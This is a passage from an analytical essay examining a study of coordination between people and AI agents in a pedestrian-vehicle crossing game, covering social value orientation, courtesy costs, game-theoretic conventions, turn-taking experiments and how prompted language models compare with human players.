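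Accuracy was much higher when the robot displayed its next move as text (88 per cent) or announced it aloud (82 per cent), although videos may overstate how well these signals work, since a real street is noisy and people may not be facing the screen. According to *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025), pedestrians first judge a vehicle by its speed and distance, then look for confirmation such as eye contact or a wave from the driver. A driverless car can't provide that confirmation unless engineers add a substitute. Players in the crossing game could judge only by movement.

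## Value alignment: complementary weight on each other's payoff

Yang and colleagues' second principle, value alignment, means that two players' priorities fit together in one encounter, so that one claims the right to go first and the other is willing to wait. In AI research, the phrase usually means getting an AI system to share human values in general. Under Yang and colleagues' definition, a ruthless driver and a timid pedestrian would be aligned, but two people with identical values might not be.

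### How psychologists measure concern for others

The principle borrows a measure from psychology. Social value orientation (SVO) is the weight a person gives to somebody else's payoff relative to their own. To measure it, Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, had people divide money between themselves and a stranger six times. In one item, for example, a person takes any amount from 50 to 100, and the stranger gets 150 minus that amount. The six choices give an angle:

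SVO = arctan((average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50))

Someone who always gives the stranger as much as possible keeps 70 on average and gives 86.7, for a score of 61 degrees. Someone who cares only about their own money scores within 8 degrees of zero. Murphy and colleagues call people between about 22 and 57 degrees prosocial, and people between −12 and 22 individualistic. They compared their questionnaire with two older ones in a sample of 56 people at a European university. Averaged across the three questionnaires, 59 per cent of people came out as prosocial and 35 per cent as individualistic.

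The angle is fairly stable. De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022), in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, gave the six items to 495 Dutch adults every month for six months. The average angle was 28 degrees. Among those who answered every time, the intra-class correlation was 0.78, where 1 would mean that nobody's score ever changed. But the angle predicts behaviour only weakly. When Murphy and colleagues had 100 other people play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the correlation between angle and cooperation was 0.24, so the angle accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in choices.

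### When two orientations fit together

Models of driving usually turn the angle into a formula for what a person is trying to maximise. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation (2022)*, which is about a vehicle meeting a pedestrian, gives the standard version:

utility = cos φ × (own payoff) + sin φ × (other's payoff)

At φ = 0° a person cares only about her own payoff, at 45° she weighs both payoffs equally, and at 90° she cares only about the other person's payoff.

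At the narrow path, going first is worth 2 points and going second is worth 1. A walker weights her own payoff by cos φ and the other walker's by sin φ, so her utility is 2 cos φ + sin φ if she goes first and cos φ + 2 sin φ if she goes second. She prefers to go first when φ is below 45 degrees. A selfish walker and an altruistic one have compatible priorities because both want the selfish one to go first. Two selfish walkers each want to go first, while two altruists each want to go second and may both wait.

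This supports the idea that complementary weights help, but not that the angles should add up to 90 degrees. In this game, two walkers agree on who should go first when one angle is below 45 degrees and the other is above it. Walkers at 10 and 50 degrees agree, although their angles add up to only 60. If both walkers are at 45 degrees, their angles add up to exactly 90, but neither minds who goes first, so each still has to guess what the other will do.

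People's ordinary orientations probably aren't complementary. If the Dutch sample is typical, most people are below 45 degrees, so two strangers will usually both prefer to go first. (The comparison is rough because the questionnaire gives a perfect altruist 61 degrees rather than 90.) To complement each other, the two strangers would need to take on different roles during the encounter.

### Estimating the angle from driving

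A self-driving car can't give other drivers a questionnaire, so *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) estimates SVO from how people drive. It models traffic as a game in which every driver maximises the utility above. The payoffs depend on factors such as delay, comfort and distance from other cars, and the researchers learned the weights on these from recorded driving. The model predicts a path for each possible SVO angle. For example, a driver at 45 degrees might brake to let somebody in, while one at 0 degrees would keep going. The most likely angle is the one whose predicted path is closest to the one the driver took.

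The method was tested on 92 merges recorded on US 101, a Los Angeles highway. The table shows the average squared error in predicted positions, relative to a simple model in which each driver treats the other cars as moving obstacles.

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Other cars as moving obstacles | 1.00 |
| Game between selfish drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each driver | 0.821 |
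| Game with an angle that the model keeps updating | 0.753 |

The game alone reduced the error by about 5 per cent, and the full model by 25 per cent. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers already in the lane (P < 0.002).

An adjustable angle lets the model fit drivers' behavior more closely, so some improvement was to be expected. The more informative result is that the updated angle did better than the best fixed one, which suggests that what the angle measures changes during an encounter. In one merge, the driver already in the lane at first left no gap, and the model estimated him to be selfish. Three seconds later he dropped back, and the estimate became more prosocial. Once the other car was in, he closed the gap and looked selfish again. A trait that stays much the same for six months can't explain this, so the angle must be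 measuring something closer to a role.

The estimates are also informative only while the drivers affect each other. In a simulated merge with a driver whose true angle was 80 degrees, the estimate was vague before the merge, converged on the right value during it, and drifted away afterwards.

### Calculating the angle from speed

According to *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction (2023)*, researchers still lacked a measure of drivers' social preferences that would apply across different traffic situations. Yang and colleagues made their own for the crossing game. At each moment, they calculate for each player

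*r*(self) = exp(α*d*(self)/*t*) × exp(α*v*(self) − *v̄*)

*r*(other) = exp(α*d*(other)/*t*)

θ = arctan(*r*(other) / *r*(self))

where *d* is the distance a player has travelled, *t* is the time since the start, *v* is the player's current speed and *v̄* is the average speed in the human games. Dividing *d* by *t* gives the player's average speed so far. The coefficient α is 2 for the pedestrian and 1 for the vehicle, to make up for the vehicle being twice as fast.

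A player who is moving fast and is ahead of the other has a small angle, and one who is moving slowly and is behind has a large angle. Yang and colleagues interpret the small angle as self-interest and the large one as altruism. They expect the two players' angles to add up to less than 90 degrees when both race ahead, more than 90 when both hold back, and about 90 when one claims priority and the other yields.

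The norm-informed agent's prompt includes both angles, their sum, and instructions to act as the aggressor and accelerate if the sum approaches 180 degrees in the early or middle part of the game, and to slow down if it approaches 0 later on. Until both players were near the conflict point, the rule-based program that played against the participants adjusted its speed to keep its own angle near 30 degrees if it was aggressive, 45 if neutral and 60 if yielding.

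The crossing game uses a different kind of measurement from the other two. In the questionnaire, one person decides what both people get, so her choices show how she weighs the two payoffs. Schwarting and colleagues look for the weight that would make a driver's movements reasonable. In the crossing game, *r*(other) depends on how far the other player has moved, which is mostly that player's own decision. The formulas also leave out the game's points, including the penalty for a collision.

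The angle can't fall below 0 degrees, into the competitive range, because exponentials are always positive, whatever the players want. Yang and colleagues instead say that competitive angles don't occur because players have nothing to gain by reducing the other's reward, but they paid participants by rank, which gave participants a reason to do that.

### What a sum of 90 degrees means

Two angles between 0 and 90 degrees add up to 90 when the product of their tangents is 1. To use this, we have to assume that each player's α multiplies that player's own motion wherever it appears. The paper doesn't specify whose α applies to the other player's distance. Let *u* be a player's scaled current speed (α times speed) and *a* the player's scaled average speed so far, with ₚ for the pedestrian and ᵥ for the vehicle. Then

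tan θₚ = exp(*a*ᵥ − *a*ₚ − *u*ₚ + *v̄*)

tan θᵥ = exp(*a*ₚ − *a*ᵥ − *u*ᵥ + *v̄*)

tan θₚ × tan θᵥ = exp(2*v̄* − *u*ₚ − *u*ᵥ)

The distances cancel. The product is 1, and the angles add up to 90 degrees, when

*u*ₚ − *v̄* = −(*u*ᵥ − *v̄*)

The sum is 90 exactly when one player is as far above the average speed as the other is below it, or when both are at the average. The players' distance from the conflict point doesn't affect this.

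Yang and colleagues don't report *v̄*, so the table uses a rough guess of 4.5. From a balanced start, both players have a scaled speed of 3, and the maximum is 6 for both. An average game lasted 6.2 seconds and ended when one player had covered the whole path, so that player's scaled speed averaged about 5.6. If the other averaged 3.4, *v̄* would be 4.5. The table also assumes that both players have made equal progress so far.

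| Moment in the game | Scaled speeds | Sum of the angles |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced start, nobody has touched a key | 3 and 3 | 155° |
| One holds the starting speed, the other is at top speed | 3 and 6 | 90° |
| Both are at top speed | 6 and 6 | 25° |
| Both have stopped | 0 and 0 | 179° |
| Both are at the average speed | 4.5 and 4.5 | 90° |

These figures reproduce most of the pattern in the human games. When one player speeds up and the other holds speed, as in the best games, the sum goes to 90 degrees. When both speed up, the sum drops well below 90, then recovers if one player brakes, swings if both brake, and stays low if neither does. The fit is worse at the start of the game. By these figures, every balanced game should start far above 90 degrees, but Yang and colleagues describe the sum in collisions as remaining below 90. They may be describing the later part of the game, or my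 guess for *v̄* may be too high.

Players with any motives would produce the same sums if they moved at the same speeds. The pattern therefore adds little to what the speeds already showed, although Yang and colleagues present it as evidence that successful players have complementary values.

#### Aligned players who crash

Suppose both players accelerate for half a second from a balanced start, reach a scaled speed of 4.5 and hold it. Both angles then stay at 45 degrees, adding up to exactly 90, for the rest of the game. The pedestrian walks at 2.25 metres per second and the vehicle moves at 4.5. They reach the conflict point together, a little under seven seconds after the start, and lose 250 points between them.

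A crash can also happen when the angles look complementary. A pedestrian is still walking at her starting speed of 1.5 metres per second and is 3 metres from the conflict point. The car hesitated earlier, but is now 12 metres from that point and moving at its top speed of 6 metres per second. Their scaled speeds are 3 and 6, so their angles sum to 90 degrees, yet both will reach the conflict point in two seconds.

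If α instead belongs to the player whose angle is being calculated, the distances no longer cancel. For two players who kept to the average speed throughout, with *v̄* = 4.5, the pedestrian's angle would be 89 degrees and the vehicle's 6. These sum to 95 degrees, so the players would still look nearly aligned just before they collided. This reading also makes the pedestrian look almost entirely altruistic and the driver almost entirely selfish when both are behaving in the same way. That defeats the purpose of α, so the first reading is more plausible.

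#### Motives the angle cannot show

A player's angle can change even if their behaviour doesn't. For example, suppose a pedestrian has moved at the average speed throughout. If the vehicle's scaled average is 1 metre per second lower than hers, her angle is 20 degrees, and if it is 1 metre per second higher, her angle is 70 degrees. She appears selfish or generous depending on what the driver did. Conversely, the yielding version of the rule-based program has to speed up to keep its angle at 60 degrees when the other player gets ahead.

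The angle also doesn't distinguish between reasons for slowing down. A pedestrian who stops out of kindness, one who stops because the car frightened her, and one who stops to read a message all get the same large angle. In Schwarting and colleagues' model, a driver's own payoff can include fear of a crash. The model can therefore account for the fact that a selfish driver may brake too before inferring any concern for others, though its estimate of what drivers want could still be wrong.

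So the sum measures whether the two players' speeds are complementary, not whether their values are. Instructions based on it can still be useful. If both players are going fast, one should usually slow down, and if both are crawling, one should speed up. However, an agent rewarded only for keeping the sum at 90 degrees would be rewarded right up to the crash in the first example, so it also needs a penalty for collisions.

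### Charging a driver for the inconvenience

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, approached the problem through what one driver does to another. They were concerned that cars able to predict people's reactions would learn to exploit them, by cutting in and relying on the other driver to brake. Their car minimises

own cost + λ × max(0, human's cost − human's cost in the alternative)

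where λ sets how much courtesy matters. The alternative is a situation in which the car does not inconvenience the human. The car gets no credit for making the human better off than in the alternative, only a charge for making them worse off. Sun and colleagues chose this over simply adding the human's whole cost, because a car would then be charged for delays it had nothing to do with and might become too timid.

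They tried three versions of the alternative:

- the car isn't there at all
- the car does whatever is best for the human
- the car carries on as it was

The choice of alternative can affect who goes first. In one simulation, a person wants to turn right while the robot car approaches from the left. With either of the first two alternatives, the car slows down and lets the person turn. With the third, the car goes first, because the person would have had to wait anyway if the car had kept its speed.

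The same thing happens at the narrow path. If A goes first, B gets 1 point. Without A there, B would have got 2, so A has inconvenienced B by 1 point. But if A was already walking and the alternative is that she keeps walking, B could have got only 1 point anyway, so A counts as causing no inconvenience. The third version therefore favours whoever was already pushing ahead, and a driver who approaches every crossing at high speed could count as perfectly courteous.

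In other simulations, all three versions agree because the human should have been able to drive on undisturbed. A selfish car changed lanes just in front of the human driver and made him brake. As λ increased, it left a larger gap, and when the human was driving slightly faster, it merged behind him instead. With a high enough λ and a third car present, the robot backed up to block that car until the human had passed. Sun and colleagues admit this may not be practical.

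One study used 153 recorded lane changes on a Californian highway to test whether people drive courteously. It inferred the cost function that best explained 100 of them, once with a courtesy term and once without. On the other 53, the model with the courtesy term produced paths closer to those people had driven. This is evidence that the term captures something about human driving, although the people may have left larger gaps for their own safety rather than out of courtesy.

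#### Which measure is closer to consideration

Yang and colleagues want AI agents to coordinate in a "considerate" way, and the courtesy term fits that word better than the sum of the angles does. A considerate driver pays attention to how his driving affects other people. If he speeds up and a pedestrian has to stop for him, their speeds may be perfectly complementary, so the sum of the angles gives him no reason to behave differently. The courtesy term penalizes him for delaying her, and also for a collision, however complementary their speeds were beforehand.

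Courtesy is much harder to calculate than the sum of the angles, which only requires positions and speeds that a car can measure. Sun and colleagues assume that the car knows the human's cost function, which in their model includes speed, comfort, safety and progress towards a goal. If the function leaves out how frightened a pedestrian is, the car won't take her fear into account. λ is also difficult to set. Engineers can estimate it from recorded driving, but the car would then be only about as courteous as the recorded drivers, and Sun and colleagues doubt that this is always what we want.

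More courtesy doesn't settle who goes first either. Suppose both walkers at the narrow path use the first alternative. Going first is worth 2 − λ to A and going second is worth 1, so she prefers to wait once λ is above 1. B reasons the same way, so each again hopes the other will go. To settle the order, they need some difference between them that both can see and both take as a reason for one of them to go first.

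## Advantage awareness: using differences between the players to decide who goes first

Yang and colleagues' third principle, advantage awareness, is that the player in the stronger position should go first and the other should let them. They consider a player to have an advantage if it starts closer to the conflict point, starts faster, or faces a smaller penalty for a collision.

### The crossing as a game of Chicken

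Suppose each player makes a single choice, to go or to yield. Passing first is worth 100 points and passing second is worth 50, while a collision gives the vehicle −100 and the pedestrian −150. Yang and colleagues use the same values in the rewards for their reinforcement-learning agents. They don't assign a value to both players yielding, because the real game continues until someone gets across or crashes. The table assumes 50 points each for that outcome, as if neither player lost points for changing speed or received the bonus. It lists the vehicle's points first.

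| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle goes** | −100, −150 | 100, 50 |
| **Vehicle yields** | 50, 100 | 50, 50 |

This is a version of Chicken, since each player wants to go if the other yields, and the worst result for both is that both go. It has two equilibria in which one player goes and the other yields, and a third in which both choose at random. If the vehicle goes with probability *v*, the pedestrian can expect

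going: 100(1 − *v*) − 150*v* = 100 − 250*v*

yielding: 50

The pedestrian's expected scores from going and yielding are equal when *v*, the probability that the vehicle goes, is 1/5. If the pedestrian goes with probability *p*, the vehicle's expected score is 100 − 200*p* if it goes and 50 if it yields, and these are equal when *p* is 1/4. At these probabilities, both yield in 60 per cent of encounters, the pedestrian passes first in 20 per cent, the vehicle passes first in 15 per cent, and they crash in 5 per cent. Each earns 50 points on average, for a total of 100.

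If both instead followed the rule that the vehicle goes first, they would earn 150 between them. The vehicle would get 100 and the pedestrian would get 50 every time, which is no less than she averaged before. The opposite rule gives the same total with the shares swapped. A rule helps more when a standoff leaves both players with fewer points. If each gets 25 points when both yield, the random equilibrium has a crash in one encounter out of 11 and a total of only 65.

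In the random equilibrium, the vehicle oddly goes less often than the pedestrian, although it has less to lose. Each player's probability of going has to keep the other player indifferent between going and waiting. The pedestrian loses more in a crash, so a smaller chance of meeting a moving vehicle is enough to make her indifferent. If her crash penalty rose to 350 points, the vehicle would go only one time in nine, and she would go as often as before.

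In the recorded games that ended safely, people did the opposite, and the vehicle was more likely to pass first even when neither player had a head start. The players seem to have used the difference between them to decide who went first, and were probably not choosing at random in the way the theory describes.

### How a visible difference breaks the tie

Suppose both players see a coin land and follow the rule that the vehicle goes on heads and the pedestrian on tails. After heads, the vehicle goes, so the pedestrian gets 50 points by yielding and −150 by going. With the pedestrian yielding, the vehicle gets 100 by going and 50 by yielding. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, and each averages 75 points over many encounters.

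This is a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In such an equilibrium, some event gives each player a private or public hint about what to do, and no player can do better by ignoring their hint as long as the others follow theirs. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) argued that rational players end up in a correlated equilibrium even if nobody tosses a coin. He assumed that they start with the same beliefs and differ only in the information they have received since, which can include experience and upbringing. On this view, play looks random only because each player is uncertain about what the others will do.

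A driver who grew up in a town where cars go first therefore already has part of the signal. But the argument doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because the random equilibrium, which has one crash in every 20 encounters, is also a correlated equilibrium. To earn 150 points, the players need a signal that both can see and interpret the same way.

Biologists reached a similar idea by studying why animals often settle disputes without fighting. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) looked for evolutionarily stable strategies, which no rare alternative can displace once most of a population has adopted them. Two animals may differ in how much they value the prize, in their size or weapons, or in something unrelated to either, such as which found the food first. The stable strategy is usually to let the difference settle the dispute without escalating.

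The difference can be irrelevant because it only has to give the two animals separate roles. Which role wins can also be arbitrary. According to *Zebra Spiders May Use Uncorrelated Asymmetries to Settle Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker argued that it would be stable for the discoverer always to win, or for the latecomer always to win. In the simplified crossing game, "whoever is heading north goes first" would likewise earn the full 150 points.

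Maynard Smith and Parker add that fights will still break out when the contestants have imperfect information about the difference between them. This could easily happen in the crossing game, where a pedestrian with the better starting position is 14 metres from the conflict point instead of 15, and the vehicle is 32 metres away instead of 30. If one player notices this and the other doesn't, both may go.

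#### Rules that survive mistakes

*Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* studies contests where the difference does affect what the players stand to lose. It finds that if animals occasionally fight when they should retreat, the only convention that remains stable is the "commonsense" one, in which the weaker animal or the one that values the prize less gives way.

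The crossing game has a milder version of this. If the rule is "vehicle first", the vehicle should keep following it unless pedestrians break it more than 25 per cent of the time. If the rule is "pedestrian first", the pedestrian should stop following it once vehicles break it more than 20 per cent of the time. These thresholds are lower in the full game, where accelerating uses up points. "Vehicle first" still works with somewhat more mistakes, which might help explain why people drift towards it, but both rules work well if people nearly always follow them.

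### Starting position, starting speed and unequal penalties

Starting position and starting speed both influenced how games ended, but the start alone was far from deciding the outcome. Cramér's *V*, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was 0.25 for position and 0.18 for speed.

Position mattered more than speed, even though a speed advantage produces a much larger lead than a position advantage if nobody touches a key. People nearly always accelerate, and a difference in starting speed soon disappears when both players reach top speed. The table shows how far ahead of the vehicle the pedestrian would reach the conflict point in four conditions.

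| Starting condition | Lead if both hold their speed | Lead if both accelerate fully at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian is closer | 1.3 s | 0.7 s |
| Pedestrian is faster | 4.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Pedestrian is closer and faster | 5.6 s | 0.9 s |
| Pedestrian is closer, vehicle is faster | −2.8 s | 0.5 s |

Position and speed favour different players in two conditions, including the last, where the vehicle is ahead if both players hold their speed but the pedestrian is ahead if both accelerate. Each player could sincerely believe they have the advantage. A norm that the advantaged player goes first helps only if the players also agree on what counts as an advantage.

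The second kind of advantage comes from the collision penalties. Yang and colleagues use the penalties to explain why the vehicle tended to go first from a balanced start, though habits from real streets could also explain it. Swapping the two penalties would be a simple test. If the vehicle still went first, habit would be the more likely explanation. If the pedestrian went first instead, that would mean people were responding to the penalties.

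If a clear advantage determines who goes first, crashes should be most common when neither player has one, but Yang and colleagues don't report how often players crashed in each starting condition.

#### From human data to instructions

The norm-informed agent's prompt covers the two kinds of advantage at different times. During the first second, an agent with an opening advantage should accelerate, and one without a clear advantage should hold its starting speed. After that, behavior depends on the penalties, so a vehicle may be assertive and keep its priority, while a pedestrian should be cautious and yield.

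In the fully balanced condition, these instructions work well together. Two norm-informed agents would both hold their speed for a second, and then the vehicle would go and the pedestrian would give way. But the instructions conflict when the pedestrian starts with the advantage. She should accelerate at first, then become cautious a second later, just as the vehicle becomes assertive. An agent that followed both instructions literally would lose points by speeding up and more by braking, and would give up a lead that people in the recorded games usually kept. The prompt includes an instruction to balance all the principles, so the model may not act this way, but nothing in the text resolves the conflict.

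Yang and colleagues don't explain which player has the "opening advantage" when one is closer and the other is faster. The later instruction is also worded wrongly, since it applies to cases where the model has received more than 20 frames of recent play, and the model never receives more than 20. Presumably most models infer what the instruction means.

### Why two copies of the same agent need a rule

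Imagine that a company sells thousands of cars with the same software, and two of them meet at a narrow bridge. If the software always chooses the same action in the same situation, and both cars are in mirror-image situations, then both go or both wait. Making the software choose at random helps only a little. In the simplified crossing game, if both players go with the same probability *p*, their expected total is

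100 + 100*p* − 450*p*²

This is largest, at about 106 points, when *p* is 1/9. With a rule that gives the two cars different roles, they would get 150.

The other two principles don't provide such a rule, because both agents following them would do the same thing at the same time. If both are going fast, for example, both should slow down, and then both are slow. They could keep switching together between too aggressive and too polite, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side.

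In the crossing game, even identical agents can be told apart, because each network receives its role as an input. Advantage awareness gives them a reason to act on that difference. Consistent with this, when Yang and colleagues had agents play copies of themselves, those without advantage awareness scored lower. Advantage awareness contributed less in the tests against recordings of people, probably because a recorded person has already decided whether to go, and an agent can often coordinate by reacting to that decision.

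### Whether it is fair for the vehicle to go first

The rule based on penalties favours the player with less to lose. On a real street, a car protects its driver in a collision but not the pedestrian, so the same reasoning would give priority to whoever is more dangerous. An elderly man who walks slowly and breaks bones easily would be at a disadvantage on every count, and would always have to wait. People could also gain priority by buying heavier cars. Traffic law often favours the more vulnerable person instead. In many countries, for example, drivers must stop for pedestrians at marked crossings, partly because pedestrians are more likely to get hurt.

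The rule based on starting position and speed is easier to defend than the one based on penalties. Either the pedestrian or the car may be closer, so each sometimes goes first, and the rule usually saves time overall. The penalty rule always lets the car go first. This hardly mattered to the participants, who spent half their games in each role, but outside the laboratory some people mostly drive and others mostly walk.

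The opposite rule would also earn 150 points if everybody followed it, so coordination alone can't justify putting the vehicle first. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, mention a real custom, the "Pittsburgh left", that favours a driver who would normally have to wait. When the light turns green, the first driver waiting to turn left goes ahead of the oncoming traffic, which works because local drivers expect it.

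#### Does an agent have to follow the existing norm?

One could reply that an agent doesn't get to choose the norm. A car that waits in a town where everybody expects it to go will cause confusion, even if the waiting is well meant. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* notes that other road users can misunderstand or resent overly cautious drivers as well as overly aggressive ones.

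The simplified game shows how strong the norm has to be for this reply to work. Suppose pedestrians go with probability *p* whatever the car does. The expected totals are

car goes: 150(1 − *p*) − 250*p* = 150 − 400*p*

car yields: 100(1 − *p*) + 150*p* = 100 + 50*p*

Going is better for the pair only if fewer than one in nine pedestrians go, but it is better for the car's own score if fewer than one in four do. If 15 per cent of pedestrians go, a car that goes averages 70 points and leaves the pedestrian with 20, while a car that yields averages 50 and leaves her with 57.5. Between these two thresholds, a car that maximises its own score would behave as if it were respecting a norm, at the pedestrian's expense. If both yielding were worth only 25 points each, the threshold for the pair would rise from 1/9 to 1/5, so it depends a good deal on how bad a standoff is.

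The calculation also assumes that the pedestrian can't respond. A car that brakes early and visibly may get her to cross even if she expected to wait. Similarly, the hallway robot that sometimes picked the unusual side still settled conflicts earlier than one that gave no signal. An agent can therefore depart from a weak norm without causing much confusion if it does so clearly and early. If many cars did this, pedestrians would come to expect it and the norm would change, while cars that always followed the existing norm would keep it in place.

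Yang and colleagues compared agents with and without advantage awareness, but did not test an agent with the rule reversed. Having live participants play with an agent that yields as a vehicle and goes first as a pedestrian would show how much the direction of the rule matters. If people adapted within a few games and scored just as well, designers could choose between the two rules based on fairness.

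### Taking turns

Two people who meet repeatedly can also take turns going first. Each then gets 100 points half the time and 50 the other half, for an average of 75. Neither needs a better position or a smaller penalty, because the visible difference between them can be who went first last time. Yang and colleagues hid partners' identities from players to prevent this.

Shirado and colleagues studied the case that the crossing study excluded. They recruited 300 people online and paired them. Each person drove a small physical robot car over the internet, watching through its camera, while their partner's car came towards them on a one-lane road. Leaving the road avoided a crash but cut the car's speed by 75 per cent. Players could earn up to $1.50 per round, but they earned less the longer they took, and nothing after 30 seconds. Each pair played ten rounds.

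In the main experiment, with 120 pairs, the cars had one of four kinds of safety assistance:

- none, apart from a warning (manual driving)
- automatic braking, which stopped the car once when something was close in front
- automatic steering, which swerved off the road at the last moment
- both

Half the pairs could also send each other the messages "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" while driving. The table shows the share of rounds in which players were taking turns giving way.

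| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Turn-taking is fair and doesn't require either player to have an advantage, but most pairs didn't find it without help. It was rare even when people drove manually and knew they would meet the same partner again. Without messages, manual drivers crashed in 10.7 per cent of rounds, and both drivers swerved in more than half, leaving the road empty.

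Shirado and colleagues found that turn-taking took two steps. First, one driver had to give way slowly and from a distance, so the other had time to notice and go straight. Then the other had to give way in the next round, which was more likely in pairs who exchanged messages. Automatic braking seems to have helped with the first step by slowing the cars down. Without messages, it raised the share of rounds in which exactly one driver gave way from 34.6 to 48.6 per cent, but it did not significantly increase turn-taking by itself.

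Automatic steering removed the reason to coordinate. Let *b* be the value of driving straight through, *c* the loss from swerving by hand and *c*\* the loss from letting the car swerve. A player who swerves gets *b* − *c* whatever the other does. Without assistance, a player who goes straight gets *b* if the other swerves and 0 if they crash. Automatic steering prevents the crash, so the player gets *b* − *c*\* instead of 0. As long as *c*\* is no larger than *c*, going straight is never worse than swerving. The share of rounds in which just one driver gave way fell to 4.7 per cent.

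Low turn-taking did not reduce people's earnings. Among pairs with messages, those with automatic steering earned about 65 cents per round and manual drivers about 56. But players were happier with partners who had given way to them, regardless of how much they earned. Low turn-taking therefore means people treat each other less well, which a total score does not measure. When cars had both kinds of assistance, players would have earned the most by alternating, but they still rarely did.

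The researchers also calculated each driver's social value orientation from how far they drove on and off the road. By this measure, 13.6 per cent of manual drivers were almost purely selfish, compared with 79.3 per cent of drivers with automatic steering. Drivers were assigned their cars at random, so differences in character can't easily explain the gap. It fits the view that social value orientation, when estimated from driving, depends heavily on the situation.

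In a supplementary experiment, 15 pairs lost their automatic steering after five rounds and did not give way significantly more often in the remaining five. Shirado and colleagues conclude that the assistance has lasting effects on how people treat each other, but 15 pairs and five rounds are too few to tell how long the effects last. The pairs had also never had a chance to form a habit of taking turns that they could return to.

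A follow-up suggests that on-screen tests may understate how willing people are to reciprocate. Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, had 120 pairs drive either physical robot cars or virtual ones, with or without automatic steering. People communicated and returned favours more with the physical cars, but automatic steering outweighed this effect when the physical cars had it.

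The agents in the crossing study receive only the last second of the current game, so they could not take turns from one game to the next even if they knew their partner. That limit is reasonable for a car that will never meet most pedestrians again. A hospital robot that passes the same nurses in the corridor every day could remember who gave way last time, and the nurses might well expect it to.

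## Whether norm-informed language models coordinate better with people

People who keep meeting at the narrow path can take turns going first. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would do the same. Five models played the Battle of the Sexes for ten rounds with the same partner. In this game, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other prefers ballet. If both choose football, the football fan gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If both choose ballet, the scores are reversed. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. The game has the same structure as the narrow-path game, with different numbers and option names.

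One partner was a program that alternated between football and ballet, a pattern people often settle into. GPT-4, the strongest of the five models, always chose the activity that could earn it more points, so it matched the program in only five of the ten rounds. GPT-4 earned 50 points and the program earned 35. If GPT-4 had alternated too, each would have earned 85. GPT-4 still didn't alternate when the researchers changed the game's wording, cover story or payoffs.

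When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next choice, it answered correctly from the fifth round onwards, or from the third if they presented the game as one between two other players. They then had GPT-4 predict its partner's choice before making its own, which they call social chain-of-thought prompting. With this prompt, GPT-4 began to alternate in the fifth round and matched the program in eight rounds out of ten.

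Next, 195 people played the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-4, with or without the predict-first prompt. They knew each opponent might be a person or a machine. In the Battle of the Sexes, people matched the predict-first version more often and scored higher with it. The scores were about 81 times as likely if the prompt made a difference as if it made none. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people scored about the same with both versions. They were also more likely to mistake the predict-first version for a person.

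Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, tabulates 15 comparisons of language models and people in strategic games, and lists this one as a case where models did worse than people. But no two people played each other in the experiment, so the comparison depends on earlier findings that people often take turns in this game. People don't always take turns in other settings, as Shirado and colleagues found with pairs of drivers. Akata and colleagues' results are better evidence that the predict-first prompt made GPT-4 a better partner than that models do worse than people. All five models date from 2023 or earlier.

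### Five newer models with recorded partners

At a crossing there are no rounds to alternate over, and the other player keeps moving while the model decides. Yang and colleagues tested whether predict-first prompting would still help there. They compared four prompts:

- The baseline prompt describes only the task and the scoring.
- The predict-first prompt adds an instruction to predict the other player's movement over the next second before choosing a speed.
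- The risk-averse prompt adds one sentence, which gives the model a personality that fears a collision more than it wants to get across.
- The norm-informed prompt adds the three principles, along with running values for the cumulative game entropy and both players' SVO angles.

Five models took over from recorded players for two seconds at a time, and the outcome-prediction network predicted how each game would end. The table compares these predictions with those for the recorded people in the same situations.

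| Model | Baseline prompt | Norm-informed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Collision more likely, going first no more likely | Collision less likely, going first about as likely |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Collision more likely, going first no more likely | Collision less likely, going first about as likely |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Collision more likely, going first no more likely | Collision less likely, going first about as likely |
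| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | Both more likely | Collision no more likely, going first more likely |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | Both less likely | Both less likely |

With the baseline prompt, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama took more risk than people without gaining anything. Doubao also took more risk, but was more likely to go first. All four models did better with the norm-informed prompt.

GPT-5.4-Mini was more cautious than people under every prompt. The norm-informed prompt brought its chance of going first closest to people's, but the model was still less likely to go first. With that prompt, it sped up at 30 per cent of the keyframes, held its speed at 37 per cent and braked at 33 per cent, which is close to people's even split between the three actions. It may have gone first less often because it sped up at different moments from people, or by smaller amounts.

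The risk-averse prompt lowered the chance of a collision, but it also made the models less likely than people to go first. Llama braked at 57 per cent of the keyframes with this prompt and at 43 per cent with the norm-informed one. DeepSeek braked at 31 per cent with both, so the norms didn't make it yield less often, but it sped up at 25 per cent with the norm-informed prompt, compared with 13 per cent with the risk-averse one.

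#### Why predicting first did not help

Predicting first did not significantly lower the chance of a collision compared with the baseline prompt. Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning strategies developed for static games are not enough for dynamic ones.

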